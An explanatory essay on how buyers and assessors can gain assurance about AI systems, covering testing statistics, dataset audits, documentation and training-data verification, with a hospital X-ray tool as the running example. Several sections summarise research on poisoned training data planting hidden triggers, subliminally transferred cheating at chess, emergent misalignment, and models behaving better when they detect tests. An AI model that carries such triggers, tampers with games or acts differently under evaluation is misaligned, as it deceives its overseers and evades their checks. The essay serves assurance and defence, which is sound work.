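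The hospital can avoid much of the contamination problem without inspecting the training data by testing on X-rays taken after the vendor finished training, which the vendor cannot have used. It would also have to leave out patients whose earlier X-rays might be in the training set, and it may need the vendor's help to identify them. If new X-rays are scarce, or the hospital is relying on the vendor's own test results, either somebody has to examine how the vendor separated the training data from the test data, or the hospital has to take the vendor's word for it.

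### Rare triggers and recognised tests

A failure triggered by one X-ray in 100,000 has about a 3 per cent chance of appearing among 3,000 random cases. The bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate would still be correct, and for most purposes a fault that rare may be tolerable. It is much less tolerable if one failure can be catastrophic, or if an attacker knows which pattern fools the tool and can produce it at will.

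Nessler and colleagues concede that random sampling from the normal range of cases cannot measure the risk of attacks, because attackers usually craft inputs that lie outside that range. Such sampling also cannot measure the risk from triggers that someone has planted by poisoning the training data.

This difficulty is routine with chatbots, because users write the inputs and can rephrase a request that the system refuses. A tester can measure how a chatbot responds to typical first questions, but Nessler and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to predict what it will eventually output to a user who deliberately seeks a particular answer.

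Testers therefore also use red teaming, in which people or other models search for ways to make a system fail. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful search is harder to interpret because the attempts are not a random sample, so the 3/*n* calculation does not apply. It shows that these testers did not find a weakness with the methods and time they had.

Testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. There is little reason to doubt this for a tool that scores X-rays, but advanced general-purpose models can often detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will measure its behaviour under test more precisely without showing how it behaves in use.

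### From the model to the application

Many organisations now build applications on a large language model that another company trained, and often connect the model to their own records. A test of the model alone will not reveal that the application searched the wrong records, or that a filter removed an important warning.

In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how testers could deal with this. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives two reasons for testing applications. The first is context, since a hospital can accept far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk can. The second is complexity, since every component a developer adds to the model can also fail.

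The pilot matched 17 organisations that were deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of them were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and someone other than the builder or deployer had to test it. The rules allowed only technical testing, not checks on process. The pilot therefore illustrates the narrow reading of assurance, applied to systems rather than models.

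Most deployers worried mainly about inaccurate or incomplete answers. Ready-made benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, helped little with this because they could not cover a company's own documents. Testers used them mostly to check for general risks such as offensive content, and had to find or create suitable test cases for other risks. Testers in 13 of the 17 projects found this difficult. At Changi Airport, one firm generated thousands of hostile prompts for the visitor chatbot, while another invented typical users and simulated their questions.

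Testers also needed a way to decide which answers were wrong. Human reviewers and language models acting as judges were each used in 13 or 14 of the 17 projects. Experts cannot read every answer in a large test, but model judges make mistakes too, so most testers who used one had people check a sample of its verdicts. A reported failure rate therefore depends partly on how accurate the judge is.

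At Changi General Hospital, an application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for patients. The testing firm SoftServe first compared the final output with an expert's answers, then added two checks inside the application. One compared the facts the model extracted from the reports with the correct facts. The other applied the decision tree in the medical guideline to those facts and compared the result with the application's recommendation. If a recommendation was wrong, the hospital could tell whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guideline. These checks required access to the application's intermediate steps, but not to the language model's training data.

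Most testers used only a few hundred cases. Even if an application had passed 300 random cases without a failure, its true failure rate could have been as high as 1 per cent, which might be acceptable for a helpdesk but not for a system that recommends follow-up for patients. In a guest article in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI estimates that it takes roughly 10,000 prompts to catch a 0.01 per cent failure rate with 99.99 per cent confidence. That estimate is much too low, because 10,000 random prompts give only about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one such failure. Reaching 99.99 per cent confidence takes about 92,000.

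The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot shows how firms test applications but not how well the applications performed. It also does not show whether different testers would reach the same verdict. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, participants asked for common standards that would let two testers of the same system reach the same outcome, and for a scheme to accredit testers.

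IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (January 2026) turned the lessons into voluntary guidance. It recommends that developers set a pass mark before testing, so that they cannot change it after seeing the scores. They should then test the application's outputs and, where useful, its components. Component tests can be worthwhile even when the outputs look good, because an application can retrieve irrelevant documents and still give the right answer, but may give a wrong one next time.

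As a rule of thumb, the kit suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If those prompts were a random sample of real use, the failure rate could still be almost 6 per cent after an application passed all 50, or 1.5 per cent after it passed all 200. Prompts that a developer writes to cover known risks are not a random sample, so these bounds may not hold. For the gravest harms, such as help with terrorism, the kit permits no failures, but IMDA acknowledges that an application that passes may still produce such content in unusual cases. The kit also repeats Mohiuddin's figure of 10,000 prompts.

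The pilot's successor, listed in the OECD's policy database as the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), opened in July 2025 and still pairs deployers with testers. By 2026 its case studies covered fields including recruitment, healthcare, education, legal services and finance, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation lists AI agents for a property company among the tested applications. In another test, of a customer service chatbot, the risks included answers that might offend users over religion, race, politics or royalty. The AI Verify Foundation concluded that developers cannot copy safeguards from one setting to another and expect them to work.

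## What does examining the training data add?

Examining the training data may show where the X-ray tool will fail on images that the hospital has not tried. It can also answer questions unrelated to performance, such as whether patients agreed to the use of their images. Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, argue that certifiers must check how representative the training and test data are as well as whether the model works, because learning from data always carries risks such as selection bias. But it is hard to draw conclusions about the model from facts about the data. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) describes the relation between the two as "notoriously complex and difficult to establish".

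### How an assessor examines a dataset

An assessor can start by checking which hospitals supplied the X-rays, on what terms, and whether the patients consented. This information is in contracts and approvals rather than in the images, and an approval for one purpose may not cover another. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems, and an ethics board waived patient consent because the study posed minimal risk. That waiver would not by itself entitle a company to train a commercial product on the same images.

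The assessor then asks how the X-rays got into the dataset and who decided what each one shows. Labels are often less reliable than they look. For the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 radiology reports by hand and used them to train a program that labelled the rest. Hernias were too rare for this to work, so they counted an X-ray as showing a hernia whenever the word "hernia" appeared in its report. Even a report with the words "no hernia" would count as positive. To estimate the error rate, the assessor can have radiologists relabel a random sample of the X-rays.

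The assessor counts images by age, sex, hospital and machine, then counts the cases of each disease within those groups. A dataset can include thousands of women over 75 but only a handful with a collapsed lung.

Software can find identical files easily and near-identical images with more effort, but finding a third kind of duplicate, several X-rays of one patient, requires patient identifiers. Checking for duplicates also reveals overlap between training and test data. Zech and colleagues had identifiers for two of their three hospital systems, and put all of each patient's images in either training or testing. The third collection, from Indiana University's network, had no identifiers, so they used it only for testing when they studied pneumonia.

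Test data can have faults too. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) examined the images behind a published test of models that read X-rays. The models received four of the images with their greys reversed, as in a photographic negative. The same four had no record of the angle of view, although the test's description required one. Two patients appeared twice, and the audit could not confirm a claim about how the data had been divided. Even someone who thinks only test results matter has reason to check the test data.

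Finally, the assessor looks for content that should not be in the data, such as a patient's name printed on an X-ray, or illegal or deliberately planted material in text or pictures collected from the web. Nobody can look at every item in a large collection, so software has to narrow the search. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents a free tool that gives developers statistics on their X-rays and selects a subset for people to review.

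### Measuring data quality with ISO/IEC 5259

An international standard gives some of these checks a common form. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), the second part of the ISO/IEC 5259 series, lists 23 characteristics of data quality, including accuracy, completeness, traceability, balance and representativeness. Jung, Restat and colleagues explain in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) that most of the standard's measures divide the number of items that meet a requirement by the number to which it applies.

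Suppose the vendor of the X-ray tool offers test results on the Indiana collection as evidence that the tool works equally well for men and women. Zech and colleagues had 3,807 images from Indiana, but the patient's sex was on record for only 1,122. The completeness of that feature is therefore:

A/B = 1,122 / 3,807 = 29.5 per cent

For Mount Sinai, the same calculation gives 42,383 / 42,396, or 99.97 per cent. The study's figure of 57.3 per cent female for the Indiana patients covers only the images with a recorded sex. The true share could be anywhere from 17 per cent, if all the other images showed men, to 87 per cent, if they all showed women. Neither extreme is likely, but the vendor could compare the tool's performance in men and women on only the images with a recorded sex, which make up less than a third of the collection.

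Completeness is easy to calculate because it only involves counting blanks. Jung and colleagues sorted the standard's measures by what an assessor needs besides the data, and the table applies some of their results to X-rays.

| Characteristic | A question about the X-rays | What the assessor needs besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does every image have a label? | Nothing |
| Balance | Does each disease have a similar number of images? | Nothing |
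| Accuracy | Are the recorded ages plausible? | A valid range, from an expert or from clean data |
| Similarity | Are some images nearly the same? | A method of comparing images |
| Representativeness | Do the patients resemble this hospital's patients? | An expert's judgement |
| Identifiability | Could someone work out who a patient is? | An expert's judgement |

The measures that matter most to the hospital are among the hardest to automate. For representativeness, the standard refers to a target population, which ISO/IEC defines as the population the project is meant to draw conclusions about, but somebody has to choose that population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) point out that "representative" also leaves open which attributes have to match. A dataset could match the hospital's patients in age and sex but come entirely from a different make of machine than the hospital's.

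Even the measures that software can calculate need interpretation. Jung and colleagues added errors to a table of hospital data and found that one measure, which counts values that occur only once, rose as the data got worse, because each typing error created a new unique value. In another experiment, they used 745,380 synthetic records to predict which patients would fall. As they corrupted up to half of the cells in the affected columns, several quality scores dropped and the model's ability to rank patients by risk fell from 0.879 to 0.776, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they trained the model on clean records and corrupted only the records it was tested on, so the experiment shows that bad inputs harm predictions, but not how much errors in the training data would.

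For medical AI, *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) collects 60 data-quality metrics and includes a guide to choosing among them. The metrics cover 14 of the 26 dimensions of data quality in the group's own framework, those that can be assessed mostly with quantitative methods. Certification is also at an early stage. The Swiss scheme that Forster and colleagues describe lists quality, completeness, representativeness and transparency as the marks of a dependable dataset, but it did not yet include its part on data. The certification company SGS offers certification to the third part of ISO/IEC 5259. That part sets requirements for how an organisation manages data quality, so a vendor could hold the certificate without anyone having checked how many of its X-rays are of women over 75.

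### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The study by Zech and colleagues is still one of the clearest examples of a fact about data explaining how a model behaves. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

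The data suggest why. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones, so a model could do well just by working out where an X-ray came from. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If *a* is the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, *b* is the share of the other X-rays that do, and ties count as half, then:

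AUC = 0.5 + (*a* − *b*)/2

In the whole collection, *a* is 91.5 per cent and *b* is 20.1 per cent, which gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they applied this rule to their test images. They also trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images.

None of this proves that the pneumonia model used the shortcut, so the researchers ran an experiment. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common in both, the model did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the hospitals it was trained on. When pneumonia was ten times as common in one hospital as in the other, the model scored higher on new images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

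A test on outside X-rays exposed the problem, and a hospital could run such a test without seeing any training data. The training data helped explain the problem and predict that the model would also perform worse than expected at other hospitals. Anyone with the table of diagnoses could also have spotted the problem before training began by doing the calculation above. The Indiana test was also fairly imprecise. Only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

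*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* later found the same kind of problem in models that lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Models trained on data from a single region also did badly elsewhere, although the researchers had expected such data to be safer. They called for developers to report routinely how patients, hospitals and image processing differ within a dataset. *RoentMod* lists other known causes of shortcuts, including patients' age and sex and the presence of tubes or pacemakers. An assessor can use this list to check, for example, whether most X-rays labelled with a collapsed lung also show the drain that doctors insert to treat it.

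Shortcuts are harder to find by examining the model alone. *Mask of Truth* hid parts of medical images and measured how well models still performed. This gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but the performance figures showed no sign of them in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, where the paper suggests shortcuts may be better hidden. *SHORTKIT-ML* compared methods that search a model's internal representations and found that they disagreed. On most of its chest X-ray models, one kind of method detected that the model had encoded the patient's sex but missed race, while two others flagged both. Because these tools are so inconsistent, a table of who is in the training data is a useful addition that takes little effort.

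### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a public list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions, which developers used to train image generators. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Much of the search compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material, so nobody had to look at the pictures. This method cannot find abuse images missing from the lists of known material, so Thiel used other techniques to look for those.

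LAION, the German non-profit that published the list, withdrew it within days. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child protection organisations. The clean-up did not change models developers had already trained on the old list, or copies others had downloaded.

The suspect entries that Thiel found made up less than one in a million of the dataset's entries. Testing an image generator might show that it can produce abusive images, but not whether its training data included real photographs of abused children, since a model can combine things it learned separately. Including those photographs also wrongs the children in them, whatever the model produces.

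### How few poisoned documents suffice

Poisoning means planting material in training data to change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much poisoned material an attacker would need. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). In every size of model, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger, but 100 were not. In the main comparison, the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

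The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. If all the documents were equally long, an inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of seeing at least one malicious document. To have a 95 per cent chance, the inspector would have to read about 1.9 million. Software can scan all the text, but only for patterns that somebody has thought to look for.

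The trigger in the main experiments produced only a low-stakes malfunction, and Anthropic wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data.

Planted text that gets into the training data may have little effect on the finished product. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how far planted text made models favour one answer over another, before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After that training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. All three models are tiny by current standards, but these results show that finding planted text gives an inspector a reason to test the model for a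 particular fault, not proof that the model has it.

A low proportion of bad data doesn't give much assurance either, at least in fine-tuning, where a developer adapts an existing model with a smaller dataset. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports experiments that mixed poisoned examples with varying amounts of clean data. In one test, two models showed the planted persona at most 8.3 per cent of the time with up to 1,000 clean examples, but 72 and 77 per cent of the time with 20,000. The result depended heavily on the kind of clean data, and the persona almost never appeared with general instruction data. A rule such as "no more than 1 per cent bad data" would therefore be a poor criterion for accepting a dataset.

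### Training data that look harmless

In the cases so far, an inspector who came across the relevant item could recognise it. But in 2025, two lines of research found that people could read a whole dataset and still not foresee how it would affect a model.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code. The broad misbehaviour did not appear when they trained the model on a comparison dataset, in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. A reader of the first dataset would have seen that the code was bad, but few would have predicted hostility in ordinary conversation, or that a change in the users'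 requests would prevent it.

The other line of research is on subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to another model through data that seem unrelated to the trait. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often came to prefer the same animal.

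Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that more worrying traits than a taste for owls can pass in the same way. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French, responded in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the same model before training. Students trained on numbers from models that had not been steered towards cheating tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent of games.

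Researchers disagree about how often this would happen outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that needs less computing power because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of that addition and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the model's instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, and in 13 per cent when given none.

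Dubiński and colleagues also found that the amount of transfer depended on the set-up. Their successful student models were all trained with LoRA, so their results do not contradict the finding about training the whole model. A buyer's risk therefore depends partly on how the vendor fine-tuned its model, which the buyer cannot learn from the dataset or an ordinary test.

Software can sometimes find these signals even when people miss them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences passed between models in all eight new tasks it tested. It also presents a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming task performance. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect partly to features specific to each model, which would explain why transfer between different models is weaker. An assessor may therefore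 learn more from knowing which model generated a dataset, and whether the student is built on the same model, than from reading the dataset.

All these experiments used language models, so they matter more to a hospital buying an assistant to write radiology reports than to one buying a tool that only ranks X-rays.

### Does a defect matter if it never shows in behaviour?

Defenders of the narrow reading can reply that a defect in the data matters only if it changes what the model does, so testers should look for that change directly. They can add that inspecting data gives false alarms, as when later training removes most of the effect of planted text, and false reassurance, as with the lists of numbers.

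For claims about accuracy, this reply is largely right. If the tool flags enough urgent X-rays in a large, fresh sample of the hospital's own patients, an unbalanced training set is no reason to reject the tool. Becker and colleagues object to judging data by a model's performance, because performance also depends on the model's design and training settings. They add that including rare cases can make a model more useful while lowering its average score. Both points are good reasons for developers not to treat a high score as proof of good data. But a hospital that only wants an accurate tool doesn't need to know whether the data were good, as long as its own test covers the patients and machines it will use the tool with.

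That proviso often fails. The hospital may have too few patients over 90 to test the tool on them, or may be about to replace its X-ray machines. It then has to judge how the tool will perform without testing it on those cases, and the make-up of the training data is some of the best evidence available. This evidence is weaker than a test result. If the training set contains no images from the new machines, the tool might still work on them, but the hospital would be wise to check first.

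The reply fails completely for claims about lawfulness and consent, because a tool trained on stolen records can behave exactly like one trained on images that patients agreed to share. The difference still matters to the patients and to any hospital that has promised to protect their data. Even if these questions are left to lawyers, someone still has to examine the data.

Testing can in principle reveal a hidden trigger, but the trigger affects behaviour only on inputs that the tester has no reason to try. Reading the data is not dependable either, because an attacker may need very few documents and a trigger can be passed on through number sequences that never mention it. Neither method can therefore justify a claim that a model has no hidden triggers. An assessor can support a more modest claim by finding out who could add to the data, what checks the developer made on outside material,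 and which models generated any of the data. Most of that information comes from the developer's own records, which may be wrong.

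## When does documentation count as evidence?

A developer's records count as evidence once an assessor has a reason to believe them other than the developer's word. The assessor may have compared them with the data they describe, or the records may be hard to fake. If a vendor gives a hospital forty pages on how it built an X-ray tool, for example, the hospital has to decide how far to rely on them.

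### What each document records

*Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, groups published documentation formats by whether they describe data, models or whole systems.

A datasheet describes a dataset. According to *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the original format covers why the dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and processed, what it is for, and how it is distributed and maintained. A model card covers a model's purpose, tests and limits, and a system card covers the same things for the model together with the filters and instructions around it. AI companies also use the name "system card" for the long safety reports they publish with new models.

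People write those documents for readers, but software writes most of a training log during training. The log can record the settings, the order in which the model processed the data, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals). An assessor can therefore use a log to check the claims about training in the other documents.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants to standardise documentation for datasets and models. Its first public draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), has a template of seven fields for a dataset and eight for a model. Only the field identifying the dataset or model is compulsory. The draft recommends describing a dataset's contents and origin, but makes the fields on a model's training and evaluation optional. A vendor could give the name and version of its X-ray tool, omit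 how it trained and tested the model, and still conform to the basic template. An annex offers a more demanding profile, and anyone may write a profile that makes optional fields compulsory, so hospitals could agree on one for medical imaging.

The draft recommends that documents be factual and precise but doesn't require it, since it uses "should" for this and reserves "shall" for requirements. It also doesn't cover documentation of whole systems, because NIST considers practice at that level less mature. For the X-ray tool, this could exclude the rule that turns the model's score into a place in the queue. The Center for Democracy and Technology had earlier asked NIST for more guidance on systems, as the civil society project CADE reported in *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

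NIST accepted comments on its initial draft for AI documentation until 16 September 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST plans to publish a final version and submit it to the US committee that can propose it to ISO and IEC as an international standard. Any such standard would be voluntary, although some laws separately require technical documentation.

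### Checking that a document exists, is complete and is true

The easiest check is whether the document exists, and even large companies can fail it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and that Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the delay.

An assessor checks whether a document is complete by comparing it with a list of what it should contain, so the result depends on the list. For example, a model card that gives only a name and version number is complete under NIST's basic template, but it is nearly useless to a hospital.

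To check whether a document is true, the assessor has to compare it with something else. Suppose a vendor's datasheet states that 6,000 training X-rays came from women over 75, and the vendor keeps an index of them. The assessor can pick entries at random and trace each one to the record at the hospital that supplied the image. If 60 out of 60 match, the calculation used earlier for test cases puts the error rate below about 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But this sample cannot reveal X-rays that the vendor left out of the index. To find those, the assessor has to start from the stored training files and look for each one in the index.

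Documents can also become outdated. A model card that accurately describes version 3.1 of the tool may be wrong about version 3.2, so assessors need to be able to trace changes to the documents, as Resaro recommends.

An unchecked document is weak evidence about the tool, but it still has some value because the vendor has committed itself to a statement that the hospital can later hold against it.

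### Pairing tests with documents in AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify toolkit puts technical tests and documentary checks in the same report. The sample report in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* (2023) covers an invented company whose model predicts which loan applicants will default. The toolkit tested the model for explainability, robustness and fairness, and the company answered 85 process checks. A "yes" meant that the company had documents showing it had done what the check describes. It answered "yes" to 32 checks, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24.

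The fairness results show why an assessor would want both model tests and process checks. Among applicants whom the model placed in one category, the error rate differed by 4 percentage points between the two gender groups. The process checks found that the company had no strategy for choosing a measure of fairness and no process for deciding which groups to compare, so an assessor would not know whether this gap was the one that mattered.

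The tests also showed that the model's accuracy fell from 50 per cent to 26 per cent when the toolkit altered the inputs. Documents, including a well-written policy on robustness, could not have shown this.

The summary page states that all three tests ran successfully, which means only that they finished, but a hasty reader could think the model passed. The company also fills in the checklist itself. Until an assessor opens a document and compares it with what people did, a "yes" shows only that the company claims to have that document.

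### How much developers disclose about training data

The best evidence on completeness concerns developers of large general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time, so people can judge completeness fairly consistently when the list is specific.

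The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may be due to a harder test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several of the others stricter.

Companies were most secretive about training data. On the indicators for how they acquired their data, the average score was 31 per cent and the median 17 per cent, with the average raised by IBM's 100 per cent and AI21 Labs' 92 per cent. On the size, languages, subject areas, accessibility and replicability of the data, the average was 15 per cent and eight of the 13 companies scored zero. AI21 Labs was one of the eight, having explained in detail how it obtained its data but not what they consisted of. A good score on one part of a datasheet therefore does not reliably indicate how complete the rest is.

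These scores cover public disclosures about flagship models from the first half of 2025, which newer models have since replaced. A company with a low score may still keep complete records and show them to an assessor in confidence. A high score doesn't establish that the disclosures are true, because the researchers did not audit the records behind them.

### How often dataset licences are missing or wrong

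Mahari and colleagues checked documents against their sources. They compared the licences that three websites listed for 1,858 datasets with what each dataset's creators had written. The datasets came from 44 widely used collections of text for fine-tuning language models. Annotators collected every licence statement they could find, then looked for one that the creators had applied to the data rather than to the accompanying code. They classified each licence by whether it allowed commercial use, required attribution, or required people to share adaptations on the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, the strictest one counted.

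The websites listed no licence for about 70 per cent of the datasets, a figure that fell to 31 per cent after the audit. Mahari and colleagues also report that the sites' licence labels were too permissive in 16 to 29 per cent of cases, but that count includes many datasets with no licence listed. Their figures also allow a narrower comparison, limited to datasets that a site labelled as open to commercial use but the creators had restricted to non-commercial or academic use.

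| Website | No licence listed | Labelled as open to commercial use | Of those, restricted by the creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 519 | 58 (11%) |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 462 | 122 (26%) |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 351 | 7 (2%) |

On Hugging Face, about a quarter of the labels that allowed commercial use of the data contradicted the creators' own terms. Contributors had often mistaken a code licence for a data licence. Some of the restrictions are debatable. The audit counted OpenAI's ban on using its models' outputs to build competing models as a non-commercial licence, and it is unclear whether that ban binds people who got the outputs from someone else.

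A later round found a problem that correct labels would not solve. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, traced the contents of 3,916 datasets to the websites and AI models they came from. Measured by volume, only 21 per cent of the text, 26 per cent of the speech and 33 per cent of the video had a non-commercial licence. But 99.8 per cent of the text, 78 per cent of the speech and 99 per cent of the video came at least partly from sources whose terms restricted commercial use. A buyer can therefore read a correctly reported licence on a datasheet and still get the wrong idea of what the original sources allow. Longpre and colleagues do not try to settle how far those terms are enforceable, which is an open legal question.

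Both audits concern public datasets, so their error rates do not apply to a medical vendor's private files. But the audits do show why an assessor should check the vendor's datasheet against its contracts with the hospitals that supplied the X-rays.

### Verifying a claim about training

An assessor can count every X-ray in the vendor's files and still not know whether the vendor trained the tool on them. The vendor could keep a lawful dataset to show assessors and train the tool on a different one.

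One remedy is to make the training log hard to rewrite. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that a developer save its training code, the sequence of data and regular snapshots of the model. The developer would give a checker only hashes of these, short digital fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters the original. The checker would then choose which parts of the log to verify. It would also take snapshots from a sample of the training chips, and the log would have to account for them.

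Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how to check such a log. They define a "proof of training data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a checker which data produced a model. Repeating the whole training run would take too much computation, and the result would never match exactly because of small variations in hardware, so they combine checks that need less computation.

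1. The data fix the starting point. The developer hashes every item *d* in the dataset, then hashes the results together with a random number *r* to get a seed, *s* = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, *r*). The seed determines the model's initial settings and the order of the data. Changing a single item produces a completely different order, so a developer cannot easily invent a second dataset afterwards that fits the same log.
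2. The model should remember what it has just seen. The checker takes the model's average error on data held back from training and subtracts its error on an item from the log. This difference should jump at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on that item. If it does not, the developer may have made up the checkpoint or skipped the data.
3. The checker re-runs part of the training. Starting from one checkpoint, the checker trains on the data in the log and measures how far the result is from the next reported checkpoint, relative to how far the model moved during that stage.

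The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved at 18 points, along with published checkpoints from models of up to a billion parameters. The checks detected logs that spliced two training runs together and logs that contained invented intermediate checkpoints. Testing 1 per cent of the data was enough to flag stages where the developer had not used some of the data it claimed to have used.

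Hidden extra data are harder to catch. The memory test cannot find them, because the checker doesn't know what to test for. Re-running a stage did reveal additions equal to 5 per cent of its data when they came from a different source, but the checker has to choose the right stage. If the checker re-ran two of the 18 stages at random, the chance of including one with hidden data would be 76 per cent if the developer had hidden data in nine stages, and 11 per cent if in only one. The checker can sometimes find the right stage by looking for an unusually large change between two checkpoints, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few stages would go undetected. Their method therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted triggers, which needed only 250 documents in Anthropic's experiments.

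The new tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training, and re-running each of the 18 stages adds roughly 5.6 per cent. The checker needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's data, code and model, which raises confidentiality problems. The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because nobody knows the data in advance. This is a serious gap for today's general-purpose models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, but it matters less for a tool trained on a fixed set of X-rays.

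*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests another approach, membership inference, which uses a model's responses to estimate whether a particular item was in its training data and so doesn't require the log. The paper lists proving that a developer did not use certain data as an unsolved problem. A copyright owner or a patient who refused consent would want that proof.

Cryptographers are working on zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that training on one produced the other. Auditors can later request calculations on the hidden data, which could in principle include the share of X-rays from women over 75. Another system proves that a developer trained a decision tree,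 a much simpler model, under a fairness constraint. Proving how a developer trained a model is still far harder than proving what a finished model computed.

All these methods link a model to a set of files. They can't establish that a radiologist labelled the X-rays correctly or that the patients consented, so an assessor would still have to trace a sample of the files to hospital records.

### Is documentation only paperwork?

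Much of this evidence supports the view that documentation is a burden with little benefit. Vendors write their own documents and have an interest in making them read well. A nearly empty model card can satisfy a template, public licence labels are often missing or wrong, and technical methods for checking training logs are still experimental. A hospital with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on testing the model on another thousand X-rays instead.

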